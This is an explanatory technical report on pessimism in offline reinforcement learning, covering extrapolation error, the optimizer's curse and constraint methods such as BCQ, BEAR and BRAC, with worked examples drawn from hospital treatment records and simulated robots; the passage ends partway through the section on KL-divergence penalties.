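# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: guarding against actions the data barely cover

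## What does it mean to learn a policy from a fixed dataset?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from a fixed record of past ones. It can't try its own decisions while it learns, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a program acts, receives the result and adjusts. Older papers call the offline version batch reinforcement learning. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) preferred the newer name in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* because "batch" already has another meaning in machine learning.

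No realistic dataset covers every action in every situation. A program that picks the action with the highest estimated value will therefore sometimes pick one that looks good only because it was rarely tried. Pessimism is a family of methods that address this by lowering an estimate when little data supports it, then choosing actions based on the lowered estimates.

### States, actions and rewards

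Hospital records are one example of a fixed dataset. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine by patients who needed extra oxygen within a day of admission. Each day the doctors had to decide whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed salt and water.

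The *state* describes the situation when the decision is made. Lee and colleagues reduced each patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatment to one of 60 states. The *action* is what the decision-maker does, here giving or not giving the diuretic that day. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, here +100 if the patient left the hospital alive, −100 if the patient died, and 0 on every earlier day.

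A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The doctors had an unwritten policy, which Lee and colleagues estimated by counting how often the doctors gave the drug in each state. The policy that produced the data is called the *behavior policy*. If many people made the decisions, it is a mixture of their policies.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for a little less. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a live discharge five days away is worth 100 × 0.99⁵, or about 95. With γ at 0.5, the same discharge would be worth about 3, and rewards several days away would have little effect on the learned policy.

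The central quantity in what follows is the *Q-value*. It is the expected total of discounted future rewards if one takes action *a* in state *s* and follows a given policy π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 95 of 100 patients in some state survive if they get the diuretic today and sensible care afterwards, and 93 of 100 survive if they don't get it today. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and ignoring the discount, the two Q-values are 90 and 86. Anyone who knew the correct Q-values for the best possible policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state, but nobody knows them.

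### Where the estimates come from

Q-learning is a standard way of estimating them. It cuts the record into single steps, each made up of a state *s*, the action *a* that the doctor took, the reward *r*, and the state *s′* in which the patient turned up next. For each step the program computes a target,

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and moves its current estimate of Q(*s*, *a*) towards it. Then it does this again, many times over, for the whole dataset.

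The reward recorded for that day is *r*. Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the program's current estimate of what action *a′* would be worth in the next state, and "max" selects the highest estimate among all the available actions, which assumes that the policy will act as well as it can from tomorrow on. The factor γ discounts tomorrow's value by one day. If a patient received the diuretic, earned a reward of 0 that day and moved to a state where the current estimates are 88 with the drug and 80 without it, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 88, or about 87. On the last day of a stay there is no next state, so the target is *r*.

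Only *r* and *s′* in that formula come from the data. The rest is the program's own estimate, and training an estimate on a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. It is useful in the hospital example because almost every daily reward is 0, and bootstrapping carries the +100 or −100 of the final day back to the day before, then to the day before that. It also carries errors back, so if the estimate of 88 was too high, the target of 87 is too high as well.

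The "max" runs over all available actions in *s′*, including any that no doctor ever took there. If the program kept its Q-values in a table, the entry for such an action would stay at its initial value. Most modern systems instead use a neural network, a large formula with adjustable coefficients that computes a number from a state and an action. The formula gives an answer for any input, just as a straight line fitted to the blood pressures of people between 20 and 60 gives a value for someone aged 110.

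The network's output doesn't show whether a value is based on a thousand examples or none. Even networks that output a degree of certainty can be badly wrong about it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that an image classifier got wrong while assigning its answers probabilities of 83% and 88%. In offline reinforcement learning, the error that comes from evaluating actions the dataset does not cover is called *extrapolation error*.

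### Learning with and without trials

In online reinforcement learning, overestimates of an action's value tend to correct themselves. The policy tries the action, the reward is lower than predicted, and training on that result lowers the estimate. In offline learning, the policy can't try the action during training, so the overestimate remains until someone deploys the policy.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested how much it matters that an offline learner cannot correct its mistakes by acting. They trained two networks of identical design on Atari video games. The active network chose the moves, while the passive one only trained on exactly the same batches of data, in the same order. The passive network generally played much worse, even though the same data was enough for the active one to learn from. Across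 57 games, the two networks rated different moves best in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated the value of some actions, and the error grew during training.

In a variant of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues froze a trained network and let it keep playing to generate data. An exact copy then continued to train on that data. The copy started out as competent as the network it was learning from, but its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. Giving the copy a larger store of past play helped somewhat, though it mostly delayed the decline.

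Copying the behavior policy would avoid the trouble, but the program would then be no better than the doctors it copied. Levine and colleagues point out that improving on the data means doing something different from what the data show, so the program has to answer "what if" questions, such as what would have happened to this patient under the other treatment. The number of such questions varies between studies. Lee and colleagues' final policy differed from the doctors' majority choice in only 2 of the 60 states.

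*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) departed much further from current practice. It used data from 3,608 patients to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure. In records from other hospitals, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while clinicians had given it to 31%. So at least 56% of patients never received the drug even though the rule recommended it for them.

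Kalimouttou and colleagues found lower mortality among patients whose care happened to match the rule. But they warn that something clinicians could see at the bedside, and that the records lack, may have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This problem, called confounding, is separate from a lack of data, so a bigger dataset of the same kind would not fix it.

Despite these difficulties, people learn policies offline mostly because learning online is worse. An online learner makes its worst decisions at the start, when it has the least experience, and no hospital would try out a half-trained policy on patients. A simulator avoids this problem for board games. But Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that an accurate simulator is hard to obtain when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, which leaves only the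 real one. Records of normal operations already exist.

In 2020, Levine and colleagues gave similar reasons for training robots and self-driving cars on recorded data. Robot trials are slow and expensive, and a trial on a public road can kill someone, whereas a driving log can be reused safely. They also hoped that a robot could draw on everything it had recorded during earlier tasks, so that experience making onion soup and carrot soup would help it make a soup with both.

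### The bandit

Many of the later arguments are easier to follow in a much smaller problem called a *bandit*, which has one state and one step. The agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and the episode ends. Because there is no next state, there is no bootstrapping, and the Q-value of an action is its average reward.

For example, a policy might choose between two drugs, with a reward of 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The dataset contains 1,000 patients who got the old drug, of whom 800 recovered, and 10 who got the new drug, of whom 9 recovered. The average reward is 0.80 for the old drug and 0.90 for the new one. Should a policy learned from this dataset prescribe the new drug?

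*Coverage* is how well a dataset samples the states and actions that a given policy would visit. This dataset covers the policy "always give the old drug" very well and the policy "always give the new drug" poorly. Jiang and Xie express coverage as a ratio. They divide how often the policy would take an action by how often that action occurs in the data, and use the largest value. The ratio is 1.01 for "always old" (1 divided by 1,000/1,010) and 101 for "always new" (1 divided by 10/1,010). The second ratio would be infinite if nobody had received the new drug. In problems with many steps, the ratio compares state-action pairs, because a new policy also leads to states that the old decision-makers seldom reached.

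A *lower confidence bound* turns the amount of data into a deduction. It is a number computed from the data that lies below the true value with a stated probability. One simple version comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie use as the starting point for their own guarantees. For *n* independent outcomes that all lie between 0 and 1, the observed average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

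of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. Set δ to 0.05. With 10 patients the margin is 0.43, and with 1,000 patients it is 0.043. Subtract each margin from its average and the new drug drops from 0.90 to 0.47, while the old one only drops from 0.80 to about 0.76. Judged by averages the new drug wins, and judged by lower bounds the old one does.

This is a simple example of pessimism. The new drug may well be better, but a pessimistic policy passes it up because ten patients are too little evidence. Clinical researchers already make this kind of comparison. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* draws on 3,051 intensive-care admissions and reports that the learned steroid policy had a higher 95% lower bound on expected reward than the doctors' past decisions.

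### Two kinds of uncertainty

The margin in that calculation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so making it one tenth as wide takes a hundred times as many patients. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same rate for estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses. This kind of uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more samples would reduce it. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness in the outcomes themselves. After a thousand tosses, one can be nearly sure that a coin is fair and still be unable to predict the next toss.

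Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on it meaning "head" and 50% on "tail", exactly as for a coin toss, but they could look the word up in a dictionary, while no book would tell them how the coin will land. In the drug record, not knowing whether the new drug's recovery rate is 0.6 or 0.9 is epistemic uncertainty, while not knowing whether the next patient on the old drug will be among the one in five who fail to recover is aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that the boundary between the two can move. If the hospital began to record a blood test that predicts who responds, some of what had looked like pure chance would become learnable.

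The rest of this report distinguishes two dangers. The first is an action sampled too rarely, like the new drug, whose nine recoveries out of ten may be luck. The second, a *hidden tail exposure*, is an action sampled often whose rare loss has not yet occurred. For example, if the old drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, a record of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of containing no such death. If a recovery scores 1 and a death scores −20,000, the drug's true average is about −1.2. Yet the average in the record is still 0.80 and the margin is still 0.043, because the formula assumes outcomes between 0 and 1 and no recorded outcome falls outside that range. Long clean records do occur in practice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite a self-driving car whose driver died in a crash, the first such death after 130 million miles of testing.

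## Why does the optimizer pick the actions it knows least about?

In the two-drug record, the drug with ten patients looked better than the drug with a thousand. The reverse could easily have happened, because a small sample's average can be too low as well as too high. But when a program compares many poorly sampled actions and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is nearly always too high. In problems with many steps, the program then trains other estimates on the inflated one.

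### Three sources of extrapolation error

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) traces extrapolation error to a mismatch between the dataset and the states and actions the current policy would visit, and lists three sources of the error.

The first is *absent data*. If no doctor ever gave the diuretic in some state, the estimate has to come from similar cases, and if there are none, it can be arbitrarily wrong.

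The second is *model bias*, where "model" means how the world would behave if the dataset were fully representative. If five patients in some state got the drug and all five improved, the data suggest that such patients always improve on the drug. But even if the true improvement rate were 80%, all five would improve about a third of the time.

The third is *training mismatch*, which can occur even with enough data. Training reduces a network's total error over the dataset, so common state-action pairs affect the fit most. If the new policy mostly takes actions that make up 1% of the dataset, the network's estimates for those actions can be poor. Giving rare pairs more weight helps only if the dataset contains them.

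For a program that keeps its values in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues worked out the error exactly. Write *Q*^π for the true value of a policy π and *Q*_B^π for the value that the dataset implies. The error ε is the first minus the second, so a negative ε is an overestimate:

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \Big[ \big(p_M(s'|s,a) - p_B(s'|s,a)\big)\Big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q_B^{\pi}(s',a')\Big) + p_M(s'|s,a)\,\gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a') \Big]$$

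Here *p*_M is the true probability of moving to state *s′*, and *p*_B is how often that move occurs in the dataset. The first half of the bracket is the error made at this step, and the second half is the error carried back from later steps.

All five patients given the drug improved, so the dataset's probabilities are 1 for improving and 0 for worsening. In this example with invented numbers, the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the values estimated from the dataset are 90 for the improved state and 40 for the worsened state, the daily reward is 0, and γ is 0.99. The first half is then −0.2 × 89.1 + 0.2 × 39.6, or −9.9. If the estimate of 90 is itself 10 too high, the second half adds 0.8 × 0.99 × (−10), or −7.9. The estimate for giving the drug is then almost 18 points too high.

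Fujimoto and colleagues proved that the error vanishes for every possible reward function only if the transition frequencies in the dataset equal the true probabilities for every state-action pair the policy visits. One example of each pair is enough if the environment is deterministic, but if transitions are random, there may be no finite number that is enough. They used this result to motivate BCQ, a method that keeps the policy close to recorded actions.

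### What taking the maximum does to errors

The formula can produce errors in either direction. If the five patients had happened to do badly, the estimate would have been too low. The upward bias arises because the optimizer picks the action with the highest estimate, which favors actions whose values are overestimated.

Suppose a bandit has 21 actions, called arms. One arm has a true average reward of 0.5, and the dataset contains 1,000 samples of it. The other twenty have a true average of 0 and one sample each. Each reward has normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. A greedy program picks the arm with the highest observed average.

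Each of the twenty estimates is unbiased, since a single sample equals the arm's true value of 0 on average. But the largest of the twenty averages about 1.87. The good arm's estimate is almost certainly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the program picks it only if all twenty samples fall below roughly 0.5. One sample does so with probability 0.69, and all twenty with probability 0.69²⁰, or about 0.0006. The program therefore picks a wrong arm about 99.9% of the time, based on a single observation of that arm, even though 1,000 of the dataset's 1,020 observations are of the best arm.

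The program errs more often when more arms are poorly sampled. With one such arm it would choose wrongly 31% of the time, and with five it would do so 84% of the time. More data would fix the problem quickly. With 100 samples of each of the twenty arms, the highest sample average among them would be about 0.19, and the program would choose wrongly in about one of every 50,000 datasets.

Decision analysts know a version of this as the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen option *i*\* and the truly best option *i′*, with V for estimates and μ for true values:

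$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_{i'} \;\ge\; V_{i'} - \mu_{i'}$$

The first step holds because *i′* has the highest true value, and the second because *i*\* has the highest estimate. The right-hand side is the error for one fixed option, which averages zero, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages at least zero.

For options with equal true values and independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The 1.87 for twenty arms continues that series. Disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, but more slowly than they first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54. The decision-maker still picks the best of those three options 73% of the time.

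The optimizer's curse is that the highest estimate tends to be too high. Picking the option with that estimate is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the options. In the 21-arm bandit, the choice itself is bad because the noise is about thirty times larger for the poor arms than for the good one. Offline datasets are usually uneven in this way because people record what they normally do.

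Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about which values are plausible. How well this works depends on the prior. Suppose the prior is that the arms' true values scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' rule then halves each single-sample estimate, but the best-looking poor arm's estimate still averages 0.93, and the choice is still wrong about 97% of the time. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the rule cuts the estimates to a fifth, and the choice is wrong about one time in eight. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply these probabilities, and it isn't clear where they would come from.

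### How bootstrapping spreads the error

Overestimating an action's value in a bandit leads to only one bad choice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, in Q-learning, the maximum selects the overestimate and bootstrapping then carries it back to earlier states.

Suppose that each update, or backup, adds the same overestimate *b*. The state before last inherits the discounted error of the last one and adds its own, giving *b* + γ*b*. One step further back the error is *b* + γ*b* + γ²*b*, and over a long chain the sum approaches

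$$b + \gamma b + \gamma^2 b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99, the value that Fujimoto and colleagues used, the limit is 100*b*. The error is 9.6*b* after ten backups and 63*b* after a hundred, so a task that always ends within ten steps stays far below the limit. At γ = 0.5, the limit is only 2*b*. If every state offered twenty actions of equal true value, each with a fresh error of standard deviation 1, every target would be about 1.85 too high and the total could reach 185 at γ = 0.99. Real errors are neither constant nor independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

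Unlike the sum, which has a limit, a neural network's estimates can grow without one, because an update to one estimate also changes others. Suppose training raises the estimate for a recorded state-action pair by 1. If the network treats the next state's favored action as similar, that action's estimated value may also rise, perhaps by 1.2. The target then rises by 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.19. The estimate is now further below its target than before the update, and the next update widens the gap again.

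Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, called this loop self-excitation and derived a condition for it. They measured how strongly an update at one input changes the output at another, and used this to compute a number that is positive when the loop reinforces itself. In their experiments, training broke down when the number was positive, and larger discount factors made that more likely. For one small network, they used training steps 450 to 500 to predict a breakdown at step 605, and it did break down then. The analysis assumes that the policy's favored actions eventually stop changing, which they observed but could not explain. It also leaves out some stabilizing techniques that practical systems use.

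Unseen actions seem to start much of this growth, though perhaps not all of it. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) reports an experiment in which a penalty kept the policy near stored actions. The growth became much smaller but didn't disappear, and preliminary evidence suggested that the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's coefficients, was also a cause.

### The Hopper experiments

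Fujimoto and colleagues tested how bad extrapolation error gets on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. Its actions are continuous joint forces, so a program can't list them all and compare their values. They used DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to output the action with the highest estimated Q-value, replacing the "max".

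In each of three experiments, a behavioral agent collected the data, and a second DDPG agent trained only on that data. Fujimoto and colleagues ran the second agent in the simulator only to evaluate it, for ten episodes every 5,000 steps.

- **Final buffer.** The behavioral agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions (standard deviation 0.5). The second agent then learned from the complete record, which included everything from early stumbling to later competence.
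- **Concurrent.** Both agents trained at the same time for a million steps on the same growing record. The noise was smaller (0.1), and only the behavioral agent added to the record.
- **Imitation.** Fujimoto and colleagues trained 15 agents, kept the best five as experts, and had each expert record a million steps for a new agent to learn from.

The second agent did significantly worse than the behavioral agent in all three experiments. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet a large gap appeared in every trial. The behavioral agent's value estimates stayed stable while the second agent's diverged. The second agent's estimates were also unstable in the final-buffer experiment, even though the data there were large and varied. To check the estimates, Fujimoto and colleagues started from 100 recorded state-action pairs,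 ran the current policy to the end of the episode, and added up the actual rewards.

These experiments were small, with five random seeds each, but the pattern also appeared on other simulated robots. Ostrovski and colleagues repeated the concurrent design on Atari games at a much larger scale and got the same outcome.

### Why expert data did not help

In the imitation experiment, the new agent failed to learn even though its data came from an expert. It quickly moved to actions the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged. Copying the expert worked well on the same data, so the data did contain the information needed to hop.

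The record lacked examples of bad actions. A careful driver's log has no entry for steering into a wall, so no recorded outcome lowers the estimate for doing that. The expert's high rewards raise the estimates for the expert's own actions, and a network extends those high values to neighboring actions that no one tested.

Fujimoto and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that has two states and two actions. The agent earns 1 for taking action *a*₁ in the first state and 0 for everything else. The best policy alternates between the states, taking *a*₁ in the first and *a*₀ in the second to get back. The dataset contains just those two steps. An older method, which estimates an action's value from recorded examples of the same action in similar states, has only one example of each action, so it uses that example for both states. At γ = 0.99 it values *a*₁ at 50.3 and *a*₀ at 49.7. Both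 values are correct for the states in which the actions were recorded. But the agent also compares them in the second state, where it picks *a*₁ and earns nothing.

Poor data with good coverage can work better. On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of completely random actions. Those tasks are small enough for random actions to cover them, so the comparison with Hopper isn't fair. Ostrovski and colleagues varied coverage within the same games and found that the passive network did better relative to the active one when the active one acted more randomly. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the previous move, made no substantial difference, presumably because it added no new actions to the data.

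The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20% of the passive network's training data came from its own actions, and it disappeared at 50%. This fits the idea that online learners correct their overestimates by acting on them.

Overestimation is only part of the explanation. Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the passive network on the active network's targets, so that it no longer bootstrapped from its own errors. It stopped overestimating relative to the active network, but still learned effectively only in the easiest games. A copy of a trained network also deteriorated when it learned only from the total rewards that followed each move, without bootstrapping. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the failure and that the underlying cause is bad extrapolation to rarely seen actions. A few errors about rare moves are enough to change which move ranks first.

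*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) removes the maximum from training. The method estimates the value of the behavior policy and takes a maximum only once, at deployment. Because even a single maximum can select an action absent from the training data, the method also adds a term that ranks recorded actions above unrecorded ones. Together, these changes cut overestimation by orders of magnitude.

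### Which unseen actions get chosen

In the 21-arm bandit, luck seems to determine which poorly sampled action the program picks. With neural networks, the choice is more systematic. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) first trained Q-values on recorded actions only, without taking a maximum, and then looked for the highest-valued action in each state. The table gives the average size of the actions as a fraction of the largest possible size. The datasets come from a one-legged hopper, a robot hand that turns a pen, and a four-legged robot in two mazes.

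| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-valued actions |
|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| pen-cloned | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-umaze-diverse | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| antmaze-ultra-diverse | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The proposed explanation is that common neural networks become nearly linear outside the range of their training data. If the estimated values are rising where the data end, they keep rising beyond that point and are highest at the edge of the allowed range. Actions between recorded ones are less of a problem because there are data on both sides. When an action controls several joints, a rising trend in any one of them is enough to move the chosen action outside the data.

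Yue and colleagues saw the same movement to the border in their experiments. They recommend layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, and found that it prevented the runaway growth. In the 2025 experiment, layer normalization barely changed which actions ranked highest. The hopper figure went from 0.95 to 0.94, and the other three stayed the same. Full force is sometimes the right action for a robot, but a network that extends a straight line beyond its data would recommend full force whether or not it was right.

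## Does it help to keep the policy close to the data?

If the trouble starts with actions missing from the data, an obvious remedy is to rule those actions out. Several families of methods do this in some form, using different definitions of "close to the data."

### What the theorems guarantee

Fujimoto and colleagues first worked out the idea for a program that keeps its Q-values in a table. They restricted the maximum in the Q-learning target to actions that the dataset, written 𝓑, contains in the next state:

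$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

They call a policy *batch-constrained* if the dataset contains every state-action pair that the policy can reach.

Their Lemma 1 is the condition for error-free evaluation from the previous section. In a deterministic environment, one record of each state-action pair the policy visits is enough to satisfy it. Theorem 2 follows, stating that the error in such an environment is zero exactly when the policy is batch-constrained. A batch-constrained policy exists from any recorded starting state if the data are *coherent*, which means that every recorded step either ends the episode or leads to a state where another recorded step starts. Data recorded as whole episodes are always coherent.

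Under these conditions, the restricted form of Q-learning finds the best batch-constrained policy (Theorem 4), provided that the learning rate shrinks suitably and the algorithm samples every record repeatedly. The proof uses the fact that Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the best values in the environment that the dataset implies. For recorded pairs, that environment matches the real one if nothing is random, and the restricted policy never leaves those pairs.

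The resulting policy is at least as good as the behavior policy from any recorded state, and it can be better. For example, if one driver found a fast route from home to the bridge and another found a fast route from the bridge to work, the policy can combine the two routes.

None of this holds when outcomes are random. The restriction rules out only untried actions. In the 21-arm bandit, each of the twenty poor arms appears once in the data, so all of them remain available and the program still picks a wrong arm about 99.9% of the time.

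### How BCQ works

A robot's joint forces never repeat to the last decimal, and neither do its states. With continuous data, each recorded state therefore has just one recorded action, and the restricted rule would reduce to copying. BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning) instead permits actions that resemble recorded ones. It chooses an action in four steps:

1. A generative model learns what the recorded actions look like in each state. It is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a recorded action into a few random numbers and the other rebuilds the action from those numbers and the state. Given fresh random numbers, the second network produces new actions similar to the recorded ones.
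2. BCQ draws *n* candidate actions from this model. Fujimoto and colleagues used 10.
3. Another network, the perturbation model, shifts each candidate towards a higher Q-value, by at most a fixed amount Φ.
4. BCQ takes the shifted candidate with the highest Q-value.

Training uses candidates from the next state in the same way, but with two Q-networks that start from different random coefficients:

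$$r + \gamma \max_{i}\Big[\,0.75 \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s', a_i) + 0.25 \max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s', a_i)\Big]$$

The two networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so putting more weight on the lower estimate penalizes actions the data barely cover. Suppose the networks value one candidate action at 100 and 70, and another at 82 and 80. The first has the higher average, 85 against 81. But with 75% of the weight on the lower estimate, the values are 77.5 and 80.5, so the second action is used to compute the target.

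The number of candidate actions, *n*, and the perturbation limit, Φ, determine whether BCQ behaves more like imitation or Q-learning. With one candidate and no perturbation, it takes the action sampled from the generative model, which is roughly what the behavior policy would have done. With unlimited candidates and a perturbation that spans the whole action range, it becomes ordinary Q-learning, with its extrapolation errors. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on expert data, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

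BCQ was tested on the three datasets on which DDPG had failed, and on a fourth. The fourth contained 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behavior policy on all four datasets. On the fourth, it clearly beat the noisy expert, which plain copying could not do. Copying did best on clean expert data.

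These results came from one choice of settings and five random seeds. With slightly different settings, BCQ sometimes became unstable on one of the simulated robots after 750,000 training steps. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model, which the constraint depends on, was producing actions unlike the data.

### Frequencies or support?

Suppose a dataset covers 1,000 patients in the same state. Of these, 980 got a standard treatment and 50% recovered, while 20 got a rarer treatment and 90% recovered. Nobody got a third treatment, but the network extrapolates a recovery rate of 95% for it. Assume the two observed rates are correct, so the rarer treatment is the best recorded action and makes up 2% of the data.

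A policy that matches the data's *frequencies* gives the rare treatment to 2% of patients, and 50.8% of all patients recover. Another option is a policy that only has to stay within the data's *support*, the set of actions the behavior policy takes with non-negligible probability. Like the first policy, it avoids the third treatment, but it may give everyone the rare one, in which case 90% recover.

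BCQ falls between the two. All ten candidates are the standard treatment with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, so (leaving out the perturbation) BCQ can choose the rare treatment only 18% of the time. That limit is useful in the 21-arm bandit, where the twenty poor arms also make up about 2% of the data, because BCQ would pick one of them at most 18% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the greedy program. But the limit depends only on how often actions appear in the data, so it restricts good rare actions as well as those that were merely lucky.

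Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, argued for constraining only the support. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, a policy that matches its frequencies will also act almost at random, even when the data are good enough to learn something much better. Writing β for the behavior policy, they consider the set of policies

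$$\Pi_\epsilon = \{\pi \;:\; \pi(a|s) = 0 \ \text{ whenever } \ \beta(a|s) < \epsilon\}$$

With ε at 0.01, a policy in this set can give everyone the rare treatment. Raising ε to 0.05 rules that treatment out, and the recovery rate is then 50%, slightly worse than copying the doctors.

How strict should the constraint be? Kumar and colleagues proved a bound on how far the learned policy's value can end up from the best possible value, for any set Π of permitted policies:

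$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\,C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta \;+\; \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right]$$

Here δ̄ is the average error of a single backup over the recorded states, under whichever permitted policy makes that average largest. C(Π) measures how far permitted policies can stray from the recorded states. It is 1 if the only permitted policy is the one that produced the data, and it can be infinite. α(Π) measures the loss from excluding better policies. A larger set of permitted policies raises C and lowers α. One step of the published proof has an extra factor of 2 in the first term, which doesn't affect this trade-off. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the first term by 9,900 and α by 100, so small errors in the estimates can add more to the bound than a fairly strict constraint does.

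A second theorem shows that C stays finite for Π_ε:

$$C(\Pi_\epsilon) \le C(\beta)\left(1 + \frac{\gamma\,(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\epsilon)}\right)$$

*f*(ε) is the smallest frequency with which the data visit any state that permitted policies can reach, and it can be tiny. A policy that takes three actions in a row, each of which the behavior policy chooses 2% of the time, may reach a state that the behavior policy reaches with probability 0.02³, or 8 in a million. The factor in parentheses then exceeds 12 million at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The theorem therefore explains why a support constraint can work, but gives little indication of how well. It also points to a weakness of constraining actions one state at a time, because a series of individually plausible actions can lead to states the data hardly cover.

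### BEAR's approximate support constraint

The behavior policy is usually unknown, so Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), approximates the support constraint. It compares a few actions *x* from the learned policy with a few actions *y* that imitate the data, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg}\, k(x,x') \;-\; 2\,\operatorname{avg}\, k(x,y) \;+\; \operatorname{avg}\, k(y,y')$$

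The function *k* is large when two actions are similar, and "avg" is its average over all such pairs of sampled actions. BEAR maximizes the Q-value while trying to keep the average MMD below 0.05.

With unlimited samples, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so constraining it would push the policy to match how often each action appears in the data. Kumar and colleagues instead compute it from small samples. Four or five actions are too few to estimate relative frequencies well, but enough to detect an action far outside the data's range. In their simulations with up to ten samples, MMD rated a bell curve as slightly closer to a uniform distribution over the same range than to another sample from the same bell curve.

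*Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) objects that this justification is largely empirical. It also reports unstable value estimates from BEAR on some narrow datasets.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin on data from half-trained policies, where BCQ often scored about the same as plain copying. On completely random data, BEAR did well and BCQ did poorly. An ordinary algorithm with no constraint also did well, because a random behavior policy leaves few actions untried. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

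### Penalties instead of limits

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of these design choices matter. Their framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor-critic), subtracts a penalty for moving away from the behavior policy:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\, \beta(\cdot|s)\big)$$

D measures the difference between two distributions over actions, and α (a plain number here, unrelated to the α(Π) above) sets its price. A second version also puts the penalty into the training target:

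$$r + \gamma\Big(Q(s',a') - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\, \beta(\cdot|s')\big)\Big)$$

Departing from the data at a later step then lowers the value of the current action, so the policy also learns to avoid states where it would depart.

One common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's actions of log π(*a*|*s*) − log β(*a*|*s*). For a single state with known Q-values, the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form:

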